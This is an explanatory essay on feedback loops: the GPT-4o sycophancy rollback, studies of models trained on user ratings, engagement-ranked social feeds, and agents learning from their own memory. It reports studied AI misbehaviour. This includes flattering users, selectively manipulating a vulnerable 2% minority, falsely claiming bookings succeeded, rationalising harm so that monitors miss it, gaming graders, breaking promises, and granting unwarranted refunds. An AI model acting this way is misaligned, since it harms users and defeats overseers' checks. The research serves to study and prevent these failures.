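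Some expert testers on OpenAI's staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company was also researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but hadn't yet made that work part of the release process.

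OpenAI therefore had to choose between trusting favourable numbers and heeding a few people's unease. It launched, and later described this as "the wrong call". Lambert finds the mistake easy to understand, estimating that a release like this involves hundreds of signals, so many that it's tempting to assume they cover everything important. Lambert thinks the model became sycophantic through an error in training and evaluation, which fits the published account, though some people Lambert knows in the field suspected that OpenAI had done it on purpose.

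### The rollback, and what OpenAI promised

The episode lasted less than a week:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the rollout.
- Friday 25 April: The rollout finished.
- Sunday 27 April: After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly.
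- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- Friday 2 May: It published its longer explanation.

The quick reversal stopped a possible loop early. If OpenAI had kept the update and trained the next version on users' ratings of it, the flattery could have reinforced itself. The account is good evidence that users can approve of a model that behaves badly, but it is much weaker evidence about the consequences for users because it doesn't measure how many were harmed.

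OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its offline and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

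Outsiders cannot easily tell how fully OpenAI has kept these promises, since a launch it blocks may leave no public trace. There is some sign that training has changed. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which measured sycophancy in 106 language models, cites a document that records the GPT-4o rollback and describes a training reward aimed at sycophancy. Such a reward adds part of the missing outcome to the score, but it works only as well as the method for recognising sycophancy.

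Newer models don't seem to be more sycophantic overall. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time. This is mildly reassuring about the market, but it is weak evidence about whether any one company's release process works.

### A controlled study of the mechanism

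OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied that effect by itself the year before. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to be safe, and repeated this cycle:

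1. The current model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulator rates the conversations, and the best and worst receive a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. An algorithm called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) makes the model's approved replies more likely and its disapproved replies less likely. KTO suits this kind of data because it doesn't need two rated answers to the same prompt.
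4. The new model starts the next round.

The researchers stopped when ratings levelled off and kept the version with the highest ratings, as a company probably would. They tried four settings, all designed so that a harmful reply could earn a good rating:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards support for it | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
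| Booking help | Wants a ticket but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives higher ratings after trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

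The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because KTO has no special way to find new strategies. It can only reinforce what the model happens to say, and the model's safety training made harmful replies rare at the start. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to steer the training towards harmful ones.

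### When only 2% of users are gameable

Realistically, not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran that setting with two kinds of user. Most gave sensible ratings, but a minority gave ratings the chatbot could game. The background text described this minority as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent.

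Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the description didn't call anyone gullible and other details distinguished the two groups.

Some invented ratings show why training would find such a small group:

| Chatbot's policy | Average rating from the 98% | Average rating from the 2% | Overall average |
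|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Harmful to everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Harmful only to the 2% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Harming everyone would lower the score sharply, so the majority's sensible ratings protect the majority, but they don't protect the 2% of users who are vulnerable. Targeting that group raises the overall average by only 0.012, which a company could easily overlook, but it raises the rating of each affected conversation by 0.6. Because training adjusts the model conversation by conversation, the incentive is strong in conversations with vulnerable users. Detecting harm to such a small group after release is a separate statistical problem.

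Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on two public sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of the users in therapy conversations were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. This makes sense because the benchmark questions contained none of the personal details that triggered the harmful replies.

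### Two repairs that partly backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human judgements about safe and unsafe replies. These made up as much as 75% of the training data. The harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly declined, but benchmark results improved, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the fix had worked.

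The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried guiding its judgments with a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they trained the chatbot against the flagged conversations instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

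In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer people away from booking at all, for example by casting doubt on their travel plans. A customer would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but might never realise that a warning about bad weather in New York was an excuse for a broken booking tool.

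Filtering had a different weakness in therapy talk and political questions, where the judge could recognise most of the bad conversations but the chatbot still learned harmful habits from borderline ones that got through. Judges may still help detect obvious harm. But they have to check conversations like those in training, because other prompts may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Usually only the developer has such conversations.

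Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even though the researchers had never trained on written reasoning. A monitor looking for openly stated bad intentions would have found very few.

### Would real users give such ratings?

One objection is that the researchers wrote the simulated users and so in effect decided what those users would reward. The researchers also call the action-advice setting unrealistic. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether manipulation gets worse over a long relationship.

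Williams and colleagues reply that a trial with real users would be expensive and, in settings like drug use, possibly unethical. They argue that the 2% result makes perfect realism unnecessary, since it is enough for a small minority of users to rate harmful replies well. They also point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators. As for model size, they found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though even the largest of these is small compared with the leading models.

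*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) provides better evidence about real ratings. The study used an automated classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. It measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their own moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to the average conversation.

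Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. When users had apparently adopted false beliefs, their ratings were again above average. When users had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent messages it had written, and then regretted it, ratings were well below average. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users have noticed, but they fail when users still hold the false belief, which is when an outside check is most needed.

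This evidence has limits too. Severe risks were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary Claude conversations. People choose whether to leave a rating, the classifier makes mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Developers seldom train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. They often use a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would choose. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as disempowering as the unselected ones, so the preference model neither worsened the problem much nor removed it.

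### What sycophancy does to people

Experiments can supply the comparison that ratings from ordinary use lack. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) begins by measuring how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

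Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic one endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Its users were 25% more convinced that they had been right than the other group, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of the same title (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality.

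Those conditions could produce a self-confirming loop. But the experiment measured only what people said they intended to do after one conversation, so it doesn't show how many friendships suffered.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a more encouraging result in an experiment with 1,500 participants. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, gifts to strangers and stock-market forecasts. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to the chatbot than if they didn't. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the chats would move people further apart.

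This is probably because slanted advice can still contain useful information. On questions with a correct answer, the chatbot made participants more accurate, and people who are used to flattery may discount it. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the opposing groups converged less but still ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot. Participants who seldom used AI also converged less.

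In Cheng and colleagues' study, people preferred a chatbot with roughly the commercial level of sycophancy to one with much less. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a chatbot that was much more sycophantic than the commercial level less useful and less enjoyable than one at that level. These results could both hold if approval rises with flattery up to about the present level and then falls. In that case, user ratings would discourage a company from making its chatbot either more sycophantic or more candid than it is now.

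The subject matter may also explain part of the difference. Someone choosing investments can use a fact the chatbot mentions in passing. But people describing a quarrel have usually told only one side of it, and Cheng and colleagues found in a preprint that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

### Larger models, and models that track their grader

User ratings are probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found it in models that had not yet been trained on feedback, although a later attempt failed to find it in OpenAI's base models. The paper also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning, the later training meant to make models helpful and safe, amplified sycophancy. Removing the thumbs signal might therefore not remove the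 behaviour.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, that biased approval affects larger models too. They collected conversations with simulated users, some with biased preferences, and further trained each of four open models (27 to 235 billion parameters) on the conversations those users had liked. To measure dishonesty, they asked a model in a neutral setting what it believed, then checked whether it contradicted that belief under pressure.

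Training on conversations that biased users preferred consistently produced more dishonesty than training on those that normal users preferred. The gap was larger when the models imitated the preferred conversations than when the researchers used KTO. The experiment addresses concerns about model size better than concerns about realism, because its users' preferences were again simulated.

A model might also learn a more general strategy than flattery, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect from outside because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do the job well, as long as the grader rewards good work.

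Højmark and colleagues separated what the grader rewards from what the developer wants by changing what a model believed about each. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents stating that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They gave both copies a coding task that required promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but that could be finished only by breaking the promise.

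The researchers tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that left out safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

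If a chatbot acquired this habit from user approval, it could be candid when it took the grader to be a safety evaluator and flattering when it took the grader to be the user. Passing a sycophancy test would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary conversations. This is an extrapolation from a study of one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks, where the grader was an automated program rather than a person pressing a thumbs-up button. Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may reason about graders in coding tasks and still rely on simpler habits of pleasing people in ordinary chat.

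## If people keep watching, is the system harming them?

In most social media feeds, stopping to look at a post counts as approval, whereas a chatbot user has to press a button to approve of an answer. Companies call such signals *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time, and they use it as the main success score for ranking posts. The obvious defence of engagement is that people who disliked a feed would stop using it.

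### How a feed learns from its own output

Users of X (formerly Twitter) write about 400 million posts a day, and each of them reads a few hundred, according to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The company lives on advertising, so it wants people to enjoy themselves and stay. But that goal is too vague to settle which post should come next, and predicted engagement fills the gap. A typical feed works like this:

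1. The system removes illegal material and picks a pool of candidate posts for the user.
2. A model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each candidate in various ways. Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, explain.
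3. The system combines the predictions into one number, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement and each w is the weight the company gives it.
4. The user sees the highest-scoring posts, with advertisements in between.
5. The system logs what the user does, and the company retrains the model on the logs.

The weights strongly affect which posts a user sees first. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's garden and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154. A post insulting the user's political party has a 1% chance of a like and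 a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28 and appears first. If the user replies angrily, the system logs another example of them engaging with an insult.

A slower loop also affects the same user. People follow accounts the feed has shown them, and then keep seeing those accounts even if they switch to a feed sorted by time.

Other people's behaviour also affects what a user sees. A post that attracts early replies can rise in many users' feeds, where it attracts more replies. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combines a mathematical model of this process with controlled experiments. Rewarding engagement and personalising the rankings together made the audience more polarised and led it to consume more extreme content.

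Finally, creators adapt to what spreads. Journalists, politicians and influencers can see which of their posts do well, so they have a strong incentive to write more like them. This changes the supply of posts, so even an unranked feed would contain more of that kind. This loop is the hardest of these to study, because an experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds leaves creators' incentives almost unchanged.

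### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking picked with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD).

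| What users judged | Ranked tweets compared with recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| The reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one, political tweets only | −0.18 |

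Twitter's internal experiments had already found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. So ranking raised the success score even though users were less satisfied with the political tweets it chose. For tweets in general, users slightly preferred the ranked ones and felt a little happier reading them, which doesn't fit a simple story of exploitation.

Epstein and colleagues looked for a similar gap in users' values. They asked 715 US users of X how much they valued tradition, caring, independence and so on, and had a language model label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. Those posts broadly matched the person's own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the ones the ranking promoted correlated negatively with those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a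 replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

The researchers suggest that people mostly like and repost what they agree with but often reply in order to argue. Because X gives replies so much weight, arguing would then bring people more posts to argue with. This would be the same kind of feedback loop as in the garden example. The evidence is thin so far, because the researchers had only 961 logged engagements with labelled values, from 149 people, and few of those were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

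### Do feeds change people's politics?

The largest early experiments suggested that feed algorithms were not harming users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one. A summary with the same title from George Washington University's IDDP (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not detectably change.

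That is good evidence that turning off the algorithm would not quickly calm people down. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm never had any effect, and a newer experiment shows why. X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could study switching in both directions. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in summer 2023.

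Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it.

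The accounts people followed probably explain part of this asymmetry. New users of the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that if these people then viewed a chronological feed, it would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. A chronological feed is therefore a poor control for someone who has spent years choosing accounts from an algorithm's suggestions, as most people in the 2020 experiments presumably had.

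People who pick the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so the asymmetry may not be entirely due to follow lists. Neither switch changed *affective polarisation*, which is dislike of people in the other party. A shift to the right isn't a harm in itself, since many people would call it an improvement. But the result does establish that a feed can change the people whose behaviour it learns from.

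Researchers can also leave the platform's algorithm in place and rearrange its output. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a paper published in *Science* in 2025, reports an experiment that did this on X with a browser extension. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices and hostility to the other party, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days on their normal feeds, 1,256 participants spent a week with either a normal feed or one with fewer or more of the flagged posts.

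People who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-run trend in the United States, but the margins of error are wide, and the lower end for the warmer group is only 0.15 degrees. While scrolling, people who saw fewer flagged posts also reported about five points less anger, and people who saw more reported about five points more, but this effect was gone by the final survey.

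The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. In the published version, according to The Decoder, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X. The difference matters to a company deciding whether it can afford to make feeds less hostile.

A larger experiment suggests that the harm varies by platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, with 9,386 participants. Some promoted compassionate or curious posts, one showed posts that defied political stereotypes, and one added news from credible outlets.

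Together, the new rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, including a fall of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's own ranking was not holding as much of these users' attention as it could have. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or on support for political violence.

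These effects are very small. Stray and colleagues expect larger ones if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would adapt and because the extension used in the experiment didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

### The dispute over rabbit holes

An earlier, more dramatic claim about YouTube was that its recommendations led ordinary viewers, one video at a time, into political extremism. Later research mostly hasn't supported this. According to Milli and colleagues' summary, people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, which looks more like viewers seeking out this content than recommendations leading them to it.

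*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Watts, 2023) compared bots that replayed real users' viewing with bots that followed rules relying only on YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing. The gap was biggest for users who watched the most partisan material, so for them the recommender was a moderating influence.

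This is strong evidence against the simple version of the rabbit hole idea. It doesn't show whether earlier recommendations had helped form those users' existing tastes, and it doesn't cover what creators chose to make.

Feeds can narrow quickly without making anyone more extreme. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which TikTok amplified content matching a user's interests, often within 200 recommendations. The paper also reports that the median user watches about 90 videos a day, so 200 recommendations take a little over two days. A narrower feed probably serves someone interested in pottery well, but it may be dangerous for someone interested in extreme dieting. The engagement figures could look the same in both cases.

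### By whose judgement is it harm?

Suppose a woman spends an hour every evening watching people argue about politics, but says in a survey that she wants to see less of it. The company that runs the system has to decide whether to go by what she watches or what she says.

Her viewing is a *revealed preference*, a preference inferred from what someone does. Economists have generally trusted these more than survey answers, because a survey answer commits people to nothing and they like to give respectable ones. Platforms also have a practical reason to rely on revealed preferences, since every user produces thousands of clicks and very few survey responses.

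Her survey answer is a *stated preference*. The case for using it is that scrolling is fast and partly automatic, so a click may record what caught someone's eye rather than what they wanted. Companies already use such answers to some extent. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that adding survey responses to a ranking can improve user retention.

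Ranking posts by users' stated preferences has its own problems. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty the user had judged. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility aimed at those opponents stayed about the same. The pool was small, and half of it had come from engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better, but the problem could remain if people sincerely want to see their own side insult the other.

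A further standard is *considered judgement*, which is what a person would conclude with enough time and information. After a month away, the woman in the example might decide that the arguments had made her miserable, or that they had kept her informed and she missed them. A company could approximate considered judgement by asking people about the last month instead of the last post, or by asking them again after a break. But nobody can observe it directly, and whoever decides what counts as enough reflection has some influence over the answer.

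### When the feed changes the judge

All of these standards assume that the person consulted has settled preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Reinforcement learning usually uses a single reward function R, which gives a value to each action. The paper replaces it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including tastes, beliefs and emotions. An action by the system can change θ, which changes the value of everything the system does.

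In an invented example, a recommender can fill each of Dana's next two weeks with cookery videos or conspiracy videos. At the start, she values a week of cookery at 4 and a week of conspiracies at −2. But a week of conspiracy videos would convert her, and from then on she would value conspiracies at 12 and cookery at 1.

| Plan | Both weeks by Dana's original values | Both weeks by her changed values | Each week by the values she has at the time |
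|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery both weeks | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Conspiracies both weeks | −2 − 2 = −4 | 12 + 12 = 24 | −2 + 12 = 10 |

A system that maximises total engagement uses the last column, so it chooses the conspiracy videos. By the end, Dana gives the service a high rating, comes back every day and is glad that it opened her eyes. Two weeks earlier, she would have been horrified by this outcome, but the survey records only her opinion after the videos have changed her views.

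Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time implicitly use that last column. They also prove, for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent, that planning further ahead eventually makes influence worthwhile if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it. Over a long enough horizon, the repeated gain outweighs the bad first week, which happens only once.

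A recommender that optimized only for the next week would show Dana cookery, since 4 is higher than −2. But a system this short-sighted can promote clickbait, because it counts the click now and ignores the loss of trust later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer-term planning.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose values should count, and they find a flaw in every one:

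| Rule | Main trouble |
|---|---|
| Use the values the person has at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Use the person's final values | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Use the person's initial values | Can lock in opinions the person would have outgrown |
| Use the values the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on them, and can still reward unwanted influence |
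| Use current values, but forbid any influence on them | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Look only one step ahead | Still permits clickbait and makes the system less useful |
| Use one "correct" set of values | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Act only if no version of the person would have preferred inaction | Again, often leaves only inaction |

The rule about initial values gives the answer most people would want in Dana's case, but if she had arrived as a conspiracy theorist, it would require the system to keep her one. Following the rule can also make someone unhappy. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he turns out to hate.

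Under the last rule, influence is *unambiguously desirable* when all the person's possible selves rate the result at least as highly as leaving the person alone. Suppose the recommender could offer Dana two weeks of Spanish lessons, which she would value at 9 in total by her original values and 15 by her later ones. Leaving her with cookery is worth 8 by her original values and, say, 3 by her later ones, so the lessons pass. The conspiracy videos fail because the original Dana rates them at −4, against 8 for cookery. This seems like a sensible test for a teaching app or a therapy chatbot, which is meant to change the user, but it would probably rule out almost all political content.

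### The charge of paternalism

If the Dana table were about opera instead of conspiracies, with the same numbers, Dana would sit through a dull first week, come to like opera and be grateful afterwards. Hardly anyone would say that the recommender had wronged her. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, changing the story can reverse our intuitions even though the mathematics stays the same. So the objection to the conspiracy videos needs more than the fact that they changed her preferences. It needs a view about which changes are good, and someone has to supply that view.

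This gives critics of the engagement-sceptics a powerful argument. Adults choose to open these apps and can close them. Everyone's tastes are shaped by parents, teachers, friends or advertising, so if outside influence disqualified a preference, no preference would count. Claiming that millions of satisfied users are being harmed means dismissing their satisfaction. The people who make this claim are usually better educated than the users they worry about, and they seldom suspect that their own tastes are the product of manipulation.

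The proposed remedies make the charge stronger. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, participants reported a slightly worse experience under the new rankings, by 0.038 SD overall and 0.068 SD in the group with added news. A platform that adopted the news ranking would give people a feed they liked less in order to improve attitudes they hadn't asked anyone to improve. A system that can quietly demote "antidemocratic" posts could also demote other political posts under a different owner or government. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers behind the *Science* experiment, told Northeastern Global News that the team was careful not to remove any posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

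None of the usual replies fully answers this charge, but a company still has to choose some ranking.

One option is to give users controls and let them decide, which respects their choices only if the controls work. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls, cites users who found that pressing "Not Interested" didn't stop the feed from recommending more of the same. It adds that even a change large enough for an audit to detect may be smaller than users expect. Defaults also matter. When they joined the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants were using X's algorithmic feed, which is the default. Controls also can't settle a conflict between what a person wanted earlier and what they want now. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to order a burger,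 so the assistant has to override one request or the other.

Another reply is that a company can hold a feed to standards its users set. When Twitter's users said they didn't want the political tweets the ranking had picked, believing them wasn't paternalistic. If anything, Twitter was overruling them by showing those tweets. This approach works best when the company asks users early, before months of use have changed their answers, and keeps the early answers for comparison. It works less well when users endorse something that hurts other people.

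But paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, so the charge is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A man may enjoy a feed full of abuse aimed at an ethnic minority, approve of it on reflection and never regret it. Members of that minority didn't choose his feed, and his satisfaction doesn't justify harm to them. Much of the worry about political hostility is about harm to others, although the measured effects on hostility are small and people disagree about how much hostility a democracy needs.

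Hardly anyone defends harms such as fraud, encouragement of self-harm, and compulsive use by children, which also features in the European Commission's findings on TikTok. Respecting adults' choices doesn't justify leaving a 13-year-old alone with a feed. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* cites an experiment on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered to older users. A company can measure and reduce this kind of exposure without first deciding which of Dana's selves was right.

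## Can an agent teach itself a harmful habit from its own record of success?

An AI agent that keeps a record of its past tasks can pick up a habit much faster than a social media feed can. Each new entry in the record may influence the agent's next task, whereas a feed mostly learns from its users when the company retrains it.

### How a record becomes a habit

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide an agent into four parts that can change with experience: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. When only the memory changes, a typical cycle looks like this:

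1. The agent handles a request, such as a complaint about broken headphones.
2. A customer or an automatic judge rates the result.
3. The system stores the request, the action and the rating.
4. When a new request arrives, the system looks up relevant past cases and puts them in the model's prompt, sometimes with a success rate for each kind of action.
5. The model picks an action, and the result goes into the memory.

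The model's behavior changes because its prompt changes, while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same throughout.

Suppose a customer-service agent has explained the returns policy 40 times and earned a top rating 24 times. It has also given two refunds, and both earned a top rating. The next prompt lists a success rate of 60% for explanations and 100% for refunds, so the agent gives another refund. A larger sample wouldn't help much, because people like getting their money back, and the rate might still be 95% after fifty more refunds. The numbers in the agent's memory are all correct, but they don't show whether the company owed the customer a refund.

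### Forty tempting memories

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six past experiences, three successes and three failures, and then a new request. They ran the cases on seven leading models of the time, using the prompt format of AgentNet, an existing agent system. A person and a model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, assessed whether each response was unsafe.

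In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose an action that had scored well in the past but went against the interests of the user or the business. In the medical example, the agent responded to a user who had been shot by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave unsafe responses most often and GPT-5 least often, but no model gave any without the memories.

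The drop to zero is strong evidence that the memories caused the behaviour. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often deployed agents go wrong, because the researchers wrote the memories by hand to make a bad shortcut look good. The customer-service prompt also named the agent "CS-Optimizer-9000" and defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so an agent that chased ratings was partly following instructions. Still, a real company could easily write a prompt like that.

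An agent's memories can also weaken its safety training even when they contain no particular shortcut. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent work on 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds and write down strategies that had helped. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, although nobody had rewarded it for writing malware. Some of the drop may come from the new prompt's wording, which encouraged the agent to use what it had learned to complete the current task.

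### One refund in a hundred rounds

The researchers also let a customer-service agent build its memory from scratch over 100 simulated rounds. One model played a customer, who described a problem or asked about a policy. The agent replied, and a simulated rater gave a score and a comment, which went into the agent's memory. After every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten separate queries.

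The agent's safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. In the logs for rounds 50 to 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings and came to favor refunds whatever the customer had asked. In the same paper, models that retrained their own weights lost safety gradually. Fifty good rounds are therefore weak evidence that an agent with a growing memory will behave well in the next ten.

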